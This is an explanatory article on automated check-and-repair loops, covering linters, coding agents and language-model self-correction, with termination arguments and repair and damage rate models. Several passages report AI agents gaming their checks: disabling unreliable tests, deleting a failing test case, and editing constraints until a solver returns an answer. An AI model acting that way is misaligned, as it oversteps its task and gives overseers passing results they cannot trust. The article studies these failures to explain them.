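# Do automated check-and-repair loops converge, oscillate or degrade what they repair?

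## What is a check-and-repair loop, and what would it mean for one to converge?

A check-and-repair loop tests a piece of text or code, has a program or a language model rewrite whatever failed, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the process. Coding agents, language models that edit files and run programs on a user's behalf, work this way almost by default. They write code, compile it, run the tests and try to fix any errors. Engineers and researchers have also built such loops for cloud configuration files, staff rosters, scientific definitions and ordinary prose.

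A language model often misses part of a request on its first attempt. A check-and-repair loop gives the model a list of its mistakes and has it try again, which should produce a better result. People who build these loops often report that their loops "converge". This can mean that the text has stopped changing, that the check has passed, or that the result is correct. A loop's log can show only whether the text changed and whether the check passed.

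### The parts of a loop

The process starts with a first draft. A checker examines it and lists its violations, meaning the requirements that the draft fails to meet. A repairer then rewrites the draft with that list in hand, and the checker examines the result. One repair followed by one check makes a round, so the first draft is round 0. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, use for revision by language models, each round computes

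yₜ₊₁ = R(x, yₜ, vₜ, hₜ)

where R is the repairer, x the task, yₜ the version after t rounds, vₜ the list of violations, and hₜ whatever the loop keeps of earlier versions and reports. The equals sign is a little loose, since a language model usually samples its output and may rewrite the same input differently on another day.

Loops differ widely in the memory term hₜ. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) put every earlier draft and criticism back into the prompt, hoping the model would avoid repeating its mistakes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model polish scientific abstracts and gave it only each paper's title and the current version of its abstract.

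The stopping rule usually ends the loop when the checker accepts or when the loop reaches the retry cap, the largest number of rounds it may run. Madaan and colleagues allowed four rounds and Jiang and colleagues eight. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, note that tool builders impose caps to prevent endless repair but rarely justify the number they pick. Without a cap, the design doesn't guarantee that a loop will end, and proving that it must requires further assumptions about the repairer. A builder also has to decide what the loop returns when it reaches the cap, which could be an error message, the last version, or the best version so far (a keep-best rule).

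Suppose a town office wants a notice of at most 15 words telling residents that the water on Mill Street goes off at 9 a.m. on Monday and that the town will provide bottled water. The checker is a short script that counts words, treating "9 a.m." as two, and looks for the phrases "Mill Street", "9 a.m." and "bottled water". An invented run might go as follows.

| Round | Version | Violations |
|---|---|---|
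| 0 | Engineers will be shutting off the water supply to every house on Mill Street from 9 a.m. on Monday. | 19 words, four too many; "bottled water" missing |
| 1 | Water off on Mill Street from Monday; collect bottled water at the town hall. | "9 a.m." missing |
| 2 | Water off on Mill Street from 9 a.m. Monday; collect bottled water at the town hall. | 16 words, one too many |
| 3 | Water off, Mill Street, 9 a.m. Monday; collect bottled water at the town hall. | None |

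The repair in round 1 fixed both violations but removed the time of day. This is a regression, meaning that the text met a requirement before the repair and violated it afterward. Round 2 restored the time but broke the word limit, another regression. The text passed in round 3, and the loop ended. However, the repairer had made up the town hall in round 1 as the place where residents could collect the water, and neither of the script's rules checks for invented details.

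### What a checker rests on

The script in the example applies fixed rules. So do the checks in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026), which describes a workflow for writing definitions for an ontology, a structured vocabulary whose terms are logically related. One loop checks that every term a definition refers to exists. Another uses a logical reasoner to find definitions that nothing could satisfy, and revises only the logical statements, not the wording. Fixed rules produce the same result on the same text every time, so they are easy to trust, but only for what they test.

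Other checkers rely on execution. A compiler reports whether the code builds, and a test suite reports whether the program behaved as expected, but only on the inputs it includes. A test can also fail when nothing is wrong with the code. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of agents that write and repair software tests, the only signal was whether a test passed when rerun. That signal is of little use when an unstable environment causes the failure, because the agent keeps rewriting a test that may have had nothing wrong with it.

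Some requirements are hard to check with rules or tests, so many builders use another model to check them. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a production system that changes code across thousands of software components. Its agents' changes must pass formatting, build and test checks, and then a language model acting as a judge compares each change with the original instructions. Spotify added the judge because some agents went beyond their task, for instance by restructuring code or disabling unreliable tests. The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects itself in half of those.

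The drawback is that a model's verdict may change when the text has not. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) keeps its review by several models outside the repair loop for this reason, and also freezes the specification and the software framework's version during repair. A repairer can hardly settle on an answer if the standard changes between rounds. Fixing the standard removes that obstacle but doesn't guarantee that the repairer will meet the standard.

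The remaining option is for the repairer to judge its own work. This needs no setup, but the older evidence for it is poor where errors are subtle. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions to mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the loop barely raised its score. Reasoning that seemed consistent when the model wrote it tends to seem consistent when the model checks it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable demonstration that prompted models could correct themselves from their own feedback on general tasks, though correction did work where reliable outside feedback was available. The models in those studies are several generations old, so the finding is better evidence about the source of the feedback than about what current models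 can do.

Working systems often combine these bases. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) lists type checkers, linters (programs that flag suspect code), tests, comparison with a written specification, and a separate grader model that applies a rubric. In the goal-based loops described in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an evaluator model checks whether the user's condition is met each time the agent tries to stop. If it isn't, the agent goes back to work, until the condition is met or a set number of turns runs out. Outside programming, *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, finds self-repair loops in various disciplines, some driven by outside validation and some by the model's own critique.

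### Where the design came from

The design is older than language models. Monperrus (2018), in *Automatic Software Repair*, traces repair against a test suite to work by Stumptner and Wotawa in the mid-1990s on a toy programming language. GenProg, a system from the University of Virginia, later popularized the idea. It deleted, added and replaced pieces of a C program, using code from elsewhere in the same program, until the whole test suite passed. A failing test exposed the bug, and the tests that already passed helped catch new ones.

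GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for two defects. For 37 of the 55 defects, the reported patches did not give the right output on the test inputs. Some of the acceptance scripts had checked only whether the program exited without an error code. Of the 110 patches that did give the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. If a test fails because a feature misbehaves, removing the feature can make the test pass.

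Researchers also applied this loop to prose written by language models. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used it to produce training data. A model answered a prompt meant to draw out harmful advice, then four times criticised its answer against a principle picked at random from a set of 16 and rewrote it, with no test for accepting a revision. A separate scoring model rated the answers as more harmless with each revision, but also as less helpful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. Self-Refine, published in March 2023, turned the loop into a general method that used a single model to write, criticise and revise, and added a stopping condition. It improved performance by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, though mathematics was an exception.

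### Three meanings of "converge"

Wu and colleagues judge convergence by the text itself. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 conference abstracts ten times each, with no checker in the loop, and looked for fixed points, which are versions that the model returned unchanged. Because a model may keep changing commas or hyphens after the substance of a text has settled, they also used a looser test, which required two revisions in a row in which the edits came to less than 2% of the text's length and the word count changed by less than 3%.

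Elsewhere, "converge" means that the checker accepts the text. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) studies translation from plain English into a formal language for describing engineered systems, and it measures convergence as the number of repairs before the official checker finds zero errors. By this definition, 309 of the 604 cases converged at round 0, before any repair. The paper does not address whether further revision would have changed the text.

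Users care about convergence to a correct output. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tracks true quality separately from the checker's pass rate, and warns that treating the pass rate as quality overstates the benefit of repair. True quality can peak and then decline, depending on how often a round fixes a wrong output and how often it breaks a correct one. Measuring true quality requires a standard from outside the loop. Qi and colleagues, for example, had to write new test cases to expose many of the bad patches.

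The Mill Street notice shows how the three senses of convergence differ. Suppose the repairer returns the 16-word version from round 2 every time. The loop has then converged in the sense of Wu and colleagues, because the text has stopped changing, but not in the other two senses, because the checker still rejects the text and it breaks the limit.

If the bottled water is really at the school, the notice from round 3 is wrong, and the checker's approval of it is a false acceptance. The text may not be stable either. The loop stopped because the check passed, and the repairer might well have reworded the notice if asked for another revision.

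An example of a notice that is correct and nothing else is "Mill Street has no water from 9 a.m. Monday; the town will provide bottled water." It has 15 words, and everything in it is true. A cruder script that splits "a.m." at the full stops would count 16 words and reject the notice, which would be a false rejection. The repairer would then start cutting a notice that needed no repair.

### The courses a loop can take

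With these distinctions a run can go one of six ways.

| Course | What happens | In the Mill Street example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | The checker passes a version that is right | The 15-word notice passes under the proper word count |
| Accepted but wrong | The checker passes a version that is not right | Round 3 sends residents to the wrong building |
| Stuck at a rejected fixed point | The repairer returns a failing version unchanged | The 16-word version comes back every round |
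| Cycling | The loop keeps returning to the same two or more failing versions | The versions of rounds 1 and 2 alternate |
| Drifting | Each round gives a new failing version, no nearer to passing | Fresh wordings of 17, 16 and 18 words |
| Cut off by the retry cap | The cap arrives while the text is still improving | A cap of two ends the run one word over the limit |

Unless the loop checks for repeated versions, runs that are stuck, cycling or drifting also end at the cap, so a log entry that the cap was reached is little help in diagnosing the failure. Jiang and colleagues examined the drafts instead. The hardest task for most models was like the notice, but with an exact word count instead of a limit, and 5,272 runs across 19 models had not passed it after eight rounds. In 55.4% of these runs, the last three drafts were identical. Another 13.6% ended in a cycle of two to four drafts,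 15.8% repeated an earlier draft without settling into either pattern, and 15.2% never repeated a draft. Most failures on this task were therefore stuck or cycling, at least within the eight rounds observed.

Runs without any repeat are harder to interpret because some are drifting and others are making slow progress. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* describes what looks like a clear case of drift, in which one family of tests produced 113 consecutive failure reports, each after the full 16 retries, and no runnable test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made slow progress on Jiang and colleagues' exact-length cases, having met every requirement in 56.5% of them by round 4 and in 79.4% by round 8. A cap of four rounds would have counted more than a fifth of the cases as failures when they needed only a few more rounds.

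Comparing texts can also miss a cycle, because a loop can return to earlier failures without reproducing an earlier text. In *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of repeated repairs to cloud configuration files, individual security checks flipped between pass and fail, most often those about access permissions. The model was probably moving between solutions that each satisfied a different subset of the checks.

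A false acceptance leaves no such trace, because the loop ends early and reports success. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a loop in which a model turns a staffing problem into logical constraints and a solver looks for a roster. When a problem had no solution, a weaker model that received only a generic error message tended to keep editing the constraints until the solver returned a roster anyway. In the test-repair study, one scenario kept failing until the test case was deleted on retry 7. Spotify considers it a minor annoyance when an agent produces no change, and a frustration when the change fails the automated checks. It ranks a change that passes the checks but is functionally wrong as the most serious error, because reviewers have trouble spotting it among thousands of components.

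## Can a loop be guaranteed to end?

A retry cap will stop any loop. Without one, whether the loop ends depends on the repairer and the requirements. A few short arguments cover the main cases, and developers of code-checking tools have run into most of these cases in practice.

### Why a simple loop must repeat itself

Take a repairer that always gives the same output for the same input and keeps no memory of earlier rounds, and a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same text. Each version then determines the next one, so a round is just

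yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ)

Suppose also that texts have a maximum length, so only a finite number, N, are possible. Rounds 0 to N produce N + 1 versions, so at least two must be identical. If the version after round 7 is the same as the version after round 4, then round 8 will repeat round 5, round 9 will repeat round 6, and the loop will cycle through the same three versions for ever. So unless the checker accepts some version, the loop must eventually get stuck at a fixed point, which is a cycle of length one, or enter a longer cycle.

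This doesn't help estimate when the repeat will come, because there are too many possible versions. With 10,000 words to choose from, there are 10⁶⁰ possible notices of exactly 15 words. The argument is more useful as a test for when to stop. Once any version comes back, further rounds are pointless, so a program can keep a short fingerprint of every version and stop at the first match.

The limit on length also matters, because without it a repairer could add a comment to a file in every round, never producing the same version twice and never having to stop.

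### What sampling and memory change

Language models usually break these assumptions. Because they sample their output, a repeated version doesn't prove that the loop is trapped. Suppose every failing version has a probability of at least p, where p is above zero, of becoming an accepted one in the next round. The chance that the loop is still running after n rounds is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the loop ends with probability one, but no fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough. On average, the loop needs at most 1/p rounds. If the probability is exactly 0.2 in every round, about 11% of loops are still running after ten rounds. If it is 0.01, about 90% are.

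All of this depends on p being above zero for every failing version. If the repairer can reach a group of failing versions from which no repair leads out, choosing randomly among them won't end the loop. Randomness can also end a loop on a wrong version. When a language model acts as judge and its verdicts vary, a wrong version that fails nine times may pass on the tenth.

Memory also weakens the argument. If the repairer is given its earlier attempts, its next output depends on the history as well as the text, so even a deterministic repairer might respond differently when an old text returns. A full history grows every round, so the combined state never repeats and the counting argument doesn't apply. If the repairer is given only the last few versions, the number of states is finite again, but a cycle is certain only when that whole sequence of versions recurs. Repeats are still worth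 watching for, since most of the failed runs that Jiang and colleagues examined returned to an earlier draft.

### A quantity that can only go down

Computer scientists usually prove that a process ends by finding a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall for ever. For a repair loop, this means giving each version a whole-number score of zero or more and accepting a repair only if it lowers the score. If the first draft scores m, the loop can accept at most m repairs. It also cannot cycle, because a version that came back would need a lower score than it had the first time.

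Both parts of the condition are needed. A score that could take fractional values might fall from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on forever. If the loop accepted repairs that left the score unchanged, it could cycle among equally bad versions.

The number of violations can be too crude a score. In the Mill Street run it went 2, 1, 1, 0. Because it did not fall in round 2, a strict loop would have rejected a version that was only one word over the limit. If the score is instead the number of words over the limit plus ten for each missing phrase, the same run goes 14, 10, 1, 0, and the loop accepts every repair. Both scores reach zero only when the script finds no violations.

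A falling score limits the number of accepted repairs but not the number of attempts, so a repairer could keep producing bad versions forever, with the loop rejecting each one. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits attempts as well. Its system takes a program through a fixed series of improvement tasks while protecting the program's security. It rejects a new version if the tests fail, if the change is too large, if a protected piece of security code has disappeared, or if a static analyser (a program that looks for known weaknesses without running the code) finds more vulnerabilities than before.

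This rule lets the vulnerability count stay the same, so cycles are still possible. The process ends because it allows at most R attempts at each of n tasks, or n × R in total. The rule does guarantee that the final program has no more detected vulnerabilities than the original, but the count includes only what the checker detects. When Chen and colleagues used the static analyser as the only gate, programs lost protections that the analyser could not detect at a rate of 20.8%, compared with 12.5% with no gate and 2.1% with all four checks.

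### When two rules undo each other

A loop is not guaranteed to end even if every repair fixes the violation it was written to fix. The release notes for version 9.23.0 of ESLint (2025), a linter for JavaScript, give an example. A user has switched on two rules from different packages, one forbidding a semicolon at the end of a statement and the other requiring it. If the semicolon is missing, the second rule's fix adds it. The first rule then reports a violation, and its fix removes the semicolon, which violates the second rule again, so there is always exactly one violation left.

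Repairs that create new violations aren't necessarily a problem. ESLint's *custom rules* page, a guide for people who write their own checks, tells them not to worry about creating new violations. For example, if a fix has to put quotation marks around a name and its developer doesn't know whether the project prefers single or double ones, the guide advises picking either. If the choice is wrong, the rule about quotation marks will correct it on the next pass.

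This works because adding quotation marks can violate the quotation-mark rule, but correcting the marks never removes them. More generally, suppose each rule has a rank (0, 1, 2 and so on) such that fixing a violation creates at most b new violations, all of lower-ranked rules. If each violation of rank i has a weight of (b + 1)ⁱ, a fix at rank i removes (b + 1)ⁱ and adds at most b(b + 1)ⁱ⁻¹, which is less, while a fix at rank 0 adds nothing. The total weight falls with every fix, so the loop must end, even if the number of violations rises for a while. The two semicolon rules can't be ranked this way, because each would have to rank below the other.

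### How linters handle it

After applying fixes, ESLint runs all its rules again, repeating this until nothing fixable remains or it reaches 10 passes. It then reports any remaining problems. Before version 9.23.0, this report was the only sign that a user's rules conflicted, and many users were puzzled that the repaired file still contained fixable errors. ESLint now also warns of "circular fixes".

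The warning does not catch every cycle. A copy of ESLint's code from before version 10, in the repository of the open-source browser project Chromium, compares the file after each pass only with the file from two passes earlier. That catches the semicolon conflict after the second pass, when the file is back to its original state. A cycle of three versions would never trigger the warning and would run to the tenth pass. ESLint's *Circular fixes detected …* page suggests finding the conflicting rules by applying one fix by hand in an editor and seeing which new problem appears.

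Ruff, a linter for Python, had a much higher limit in 2024: 100 passes. Its repair loop, in *linter.rs* on GitHub, did not compare the code with earlier versions. If fixes were still pending after 100 passes, Ruff printed "Failed to converge after 100 iterations", described this as a bug in Ruff and asked the user to report it. It also reverted all its changes if a fix introduced a syntax error into valid code.

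A bug report from August 2024, reproduced on the website Good First Issue (2024), describes a failure. Someone ran Ruff on a Python file of a few lines with two rules enabled, one about blank lines and one about import layout, in a build that allowed 500 passes. The output was "Found 501 errors (500 fixed, 1 remaining)." Anyone who read only the number of fixes would think the run had gone well.

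Ruff's developers have removed some causes of endless loops in advance. In July 2024 Ruff stopped offering fixes for files that contain syntax errors, mainly to avoid such loops, though faulty logic might still produce them (Ruff, 2024). Ruff also disables conflicting rules automatically if a user selects every rule at once. For example, rule D203 requires a blank line before a class's docstring, a description written inside Python code, and rule D211 forbids it, according to *The Ruff Linter*, the documentation from Astral, the company behind Ruff.

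RuboCop, a linter for Ruby, has the most thorough cycle detection of the three. The code in gem.sh's *class RuboCop::Runner* stores a checksum of each version of the file and compares each new version with all earlier ones, so it can catch a cycle of any length. A separate cap on the number of rounds stops the run if a rule keeps making the file longer, since no version would ever repeat. The cap is 200 in a 2024 copy of the code at Code Climate, a code-quality service. RuboCop's tests check that the run aborts when one invented rule turns every class into a module and another turns every module into a class.

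Real conflicts can be less obvious. The bug report *Infinite loop detected* (jaredbeck, 2021) describes two layout rules that worked together in RuboCop 1.14.0 but undid each other's work after an upgrade to 1.15.0. A single rule can also trigger an infinite-loop error. *Infinite loop in Style/Encoding with uppercase token* (tbates-redarc, 2024) describes how RuboCop reported deleting an unnecessary comment but left it in the file, apparently because the deletion code recognized only lowercase text. RuboCop reported this as an infinite loop, but if the file really was unchanged, it was a fixed point that the checker rejected.

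All three tools apply fixes written as ordinary code, so a repeated file is close to proof of a cycle, but it is only a warning sign when a language model makes the repairs.

### Keeping every counterexample

Linters fix the current violations and then look for new ones. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which generates programs from a formal specification, works similarly but also keeps every failure it finds. It starts with a set of allowed programs and an empty list of test inputs.

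1. Search the allowed programs for a candidate that gives the right result on every input in the list. If there is none, stop and report that no allowed program meets the specification.
2. Have a verifier, typically a logic solver, search all possible inputs for one on which the candidate fails. If there is none, stop and return the candidate.
3. Add the failing input to the list and go back to step 1.

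Suppose a museum admits children under 6 free and charges everyone else. The allowed programs have the form "free below age k", with k a whole number from 0 to 100. The search might begin with k = 0, and the verifier finds that a child of 3 has to pay. The next candidate must let 3-year-olds in free, so the search tries k = 10, and the verifier finds that an 8-year-old gets in free. Only the values from 4 to 8 fit both cases. The search tries 6, the verifier finds no failure, and the process ends after testing three of the 101 candidates.

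The loop had to end because each failing input permanently excludes at least the candidate that failed, so the finite number of remaining candidates falls every round. A finite set of possible inputs would also be enough, since no input can join the list of failing inputs twice. Either way, the search and the verifier must also finish, which is one reason to restrict the form of the programs.

Now suppose the museum adds a rule that 6-year-olds get in free, without removing the old one. An ordinary repair loop would raise k to 7 to satisfy the new rule, lower it to 6 to satisfy the old one, and repeat. CEGIS would add age 6 to its list, find that no value of k gives an acceptable result for that age, and stop, reporting that the task is impossible. This is much more useful than reaching a cap, because the museum learns that it has to change its rules. A language model that is free to edit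 the requirements can hide the conflict instead, as the weaker model in the staffing study did when it altered the constraints until a roster appeared.

CEGIS may never detect that a task is impossible if there are infinitely many allowed programs and inputs. Suppose the program must return every whole number unchanged, but the only programs allowed have the form "return the number, or k if the number is larger than k", for some fixed k. Each candidate fails on k + 1, but a program with a larger k always handles the failures found so far, so the loop never ends.

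Chen and colleagues use the structure of CEGIS for language models but give up its formal guarantee. Their checker combines static analysis with the check for protected code and describes each failure in ordinary language for the model's next attempt. This lets the system handle security properties that are hard to state formally. But the model can propose the same bad version again, so the number of remaining candidates no longer has to fall, and the system needs its limit on attempts.

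A limit of this kind guarantees only that the loop stops. When attempts at a task run out, Chen and colleagues' system keeps the old version and moves on. If it rejected every version the model produced, it would still finish without raising the vulnerability count, but it would return the original program unchanged.

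## What do repair and damage rates predict?

How often a loop ends with a wrong output depends on two rates. The repair rate, r, is the probability that a round corrects a wrong output, and the damage rate, d, is the probability that a round makes a correct output wrong. If both rates stay constant across rounds, a short calculation gives the share of correct outputs after any number of rounds.

### The two-rate model

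Suppose a loop is working on 1,000 outputs, 700 of them right, with r = 0.30 and d = 0.05. On average, the next round repairs 90 of the 300 wrong outputs and breaks 35 of the 700 right ones, which leaves 755 right. If Q is the share of correct outputs, the share after the next round is

Q′ = Q(1 − d) + (1 − Q)r

Here Q(1 − d) is the share that was right and stayed right, and (1 − Q)r is the share that the round repaired. Q stops changing when repairs and damage cancel out, so that Qd = (1 − Q)r. Solving for Q gives the limit, L:

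L = r / (r + d)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation gives Q′ − L = (1 − r − d)(Q − L). Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − r − d, and after t rounds the share is

Qₜ = L + (1 − r − d)ᵗ(Q₀ − L)

In the example, the limit is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857, and each round reduces the distance to it by 35%. Accuracy that starts at 0.70 rises to 0.755 and then 0.791, while accuracy that starts at 0.95 falls to about 0.918 and then 0.896. Both approach the same limit, so after enough rounds the quality of the first drafts has almost no effect on accuracy.

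After accuracy converges, the loop still breaks about 43 of the 1,000 outputs in every round and repairs another 43. Individual outputs therefore keep switching between right and wrong, and which ones are wrong at the end depends on when the retry cap stops the loop.

Accuracy approaches the limit smoothly if r + d is below 1. If r + d is above 1, the multiplier is negative and accuracy lands on the other side of the limit each round. With r = 0.9 and d = 0.6, for example, accuracy that starts at 0.90 goes to 0.45, 0.675 and 0.5625, closing in on 0.6. This is odd because a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to be right after the next round. It could happen with yes/no questions if a model tends to change whatever answer it sees. If both rates were 1, every answer would flip in every round and accuracy would never settle unless it started at exactly one half.

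Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, recorded a pattern like this. They asked Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to verify its answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 64% to 24%, then rose to 43%. A repair rate r of about 0.54 and a damage rate d of about 0.93 would produce those numbers. But the good fit is weak evidence for the two-rate model, because both rates were chosen to explain only two changes.

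### When another round does harm

Another round raises accuracy only if it repairs more outputs than it breaks, which means (1 − Q)r > Qd, or

r/d > Q/(1 − Q)

The right-hand side is 3 when 75% of outputs are correct, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Better first drafts therefore make further rounds riskier, even with an equally good repairer, because fewer outputs need repair and more correct ones can be damaged. At 95% accuracy, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the loop repairs every error.

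In the best-known example, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 grade-school mathematics problems. It had 191 right at first, 183 after reviewing its own answers without outside feedback, and 178 after a second review. When the researchers used the known answers to leave correct solutions alone, the total rose to 195. That procedure sets the damage rate d to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. The result shows how much a perfect checker would have helped, but the method is impractical because anyone who already has the answers doesn't need the loop.

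The totals give only a range for each rate, which Reitich (2026) worked out in *Correction and Corruption*. GPT-4 started with nine wrong answers, so the first review repaired between zero and nine of them. There were eight fewer right answers afterward, so the review broke between eight and 17 right ones. The damage rate was therefore between about 4% and 9%, but the repair rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%. To measure both rates, a researcher has to record whether each output was right before and after the round.

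Better drafts may also lower the repair rate, if the errors that remain are the difficult ones. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to correct their own wrong answers to 500 of the more complex problems from the same collection. DeepSeek-Chat, which had 94% right at first, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 started at 66% and repaired 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku started at 70% and repaired 29%. At these repair rates, GPT-3.5 would break even with a damage rate of almost 14%, and DeepSeek-Chat with only about 1%. Because DeepSeek-Chat made just 30 errors, its true repair rate might be as high as the others'. But even at 29%, its break-even damage rate would be less than 2%, so most of the difference comes from its higher starting accuracy.

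### How well the formula predicts

The formula is true by definition for a completed round. It becomes a prediction when someone applies the rates measured in one round to later rounds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this on eight models and eight sets of tasks, though not in every combination. The tasks included mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The loop had no outside checker. In each round, the model saw its previous answer and the question again. Their notation looks different but the formula is the same. Their "confidence level", the probability that a right answer stays right, is 1 − d, and their "critique score" is r. They write accuracy after t rounds as

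Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

where Upp is r/(r + d) and α is 1 − r − d.

They estimated the rates from one round of correction, and the predicted curves closely matched actual accuracy over five rounds. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, and it ended up at the same level each time. This is the formula's least intuitive prediction, so it is a fairly demanding test. When they simulated a perfect checker by protecting every correct answer, accuracy climbed toward 100%, as the formula predicts when d is zero.

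Yang and colleagues call the limit an "upper bound", but it is one only if accuracy starts below it. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the mathematics problems started above the limit and fell toward it. The added words had made the model more likely to change right answers. Yang and colleagues suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest limit.

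### What changes the rates

r and d depend on the prompt, so they are not fixed properties of a model. Reitich's experiments show that they also depend on the models' roles. On 500 arithmetic problems, one model answered first alone and then again after reading another model's worked solution.

| Model answering | Worked solution from | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
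|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 0.838 | 0.674 |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 0.346 | 0.852 |

Llama 3.2 was much better than Mistral at these problems, and reading Mistral's solutions misled it more often than it helped. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, the repair rate rose from about 40% to 80%, and the damage rate fell from 27% to 6%. Adding a second model to a loop could produce either result, depending on which model gives the final answer.

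Extra information can also do harm when a model revises its own work. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the same task. This experiment measured only damage, so the extra material might have helped with programs that were failing.

The checker affects both rates because a loop normally rewrites only what its checker rejects. The repair rate is then the probability that the checker catches a wrong output multiplied by the probability that the rewrite fixes it. The damage rate is the probability that the checker rejects a right output multiplied by the probability that the rewrite spoils it. If a checker rejects 10% of right outputs and the repairer spoils half of those, the damage rate d is 5%. Improving the repairer or reducing false rejections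 would lower it.

This is why models often do badly at checking their own work. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the models tested could not reliably recognize their correct answers, and over several rounds they broke more answers than they fixed.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tried to reduce the damage directly. They independently arrived at the same break-even condition as Reitich and tested self-correction in seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of yes/no questions. o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. A damage rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

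Liu and Meng then gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that told it to verify its answer first. Its damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The gain was small because the model still repaired very little. At a damage rate of 2%, one round can lose at most 2 points, so a loss of 6.2 would take at least four rounds. The same prompt made almost no difference to models that already did little damage.

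The break-even damage rate depends on how many answers are already right, so the 0.5% boundary isn't a general rule. If 95% of answers are right and the loop repairs 10% of the wrong ones, the break-even rate is about 0.5%. If only half are right and the repair rate is the same, it is 10%.

### What newer models do

Results for newer models vary more by task than the older studies suggest. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review and revise their own answers once, without outside feedback. They published the shares of answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which can be used to calculate r, d and the limit. The table gives some examples. The logic task was to find true/false values that satisfy a formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning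 tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The results for both are from multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Task | Right at first | r | d | Right after one revision | Limit if rates held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% | 88% |
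| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% | 22% |

On the logic formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired most of its errors and broke no correct answers. It had no outside checker, but it could test its own answer against the formula. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the same model's accuracy barely changed, even though revision turned 26% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The repairs and the damage cancelled out because accuracy was already close to the limit.

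DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam to wrong ones, but still improved overall because it had so few right answers to begin with. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, which would explain why so many became wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains in the table were too small to be statistically significant.

Many current models also reconsider their answers while reasoning, before giving a final one. *AhaPro* (2026) measured this on Chinese picture puzzles by comparing the first answer a model favored with its final one. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones, for a gain of 8.4 points. Those rates would give a limit of about 79%. A model that has already reconsidered its answer may gain less from a separate round, which is one explanation Stav and colleagues offer for the small improvements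 in the Gemini Pro models.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues checked this for Llama 3 8B and found both rates nearly constant over several rounds. The assumption is less likely to hold in a loop that stops when its checker accepts an output. Once accepted, an output can no longer be damaged or repaired, so neither rate applies to it.

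Rates can also change because some outputs are harder to repair than others. Suppose half the wrong outputs have a repair rate of 60%, the other half can never be repaired, and the loop does no damage. The overall repair rate is 30% in the first round but about 8% by the third, because most of the repairable outputs have already been fixed. Using the first round's rate, the formula predicts that 34% of the errors will remain after three rounds and that eventually none will. In fact, 53% remain after three rounds, and the share never falls below 50%.

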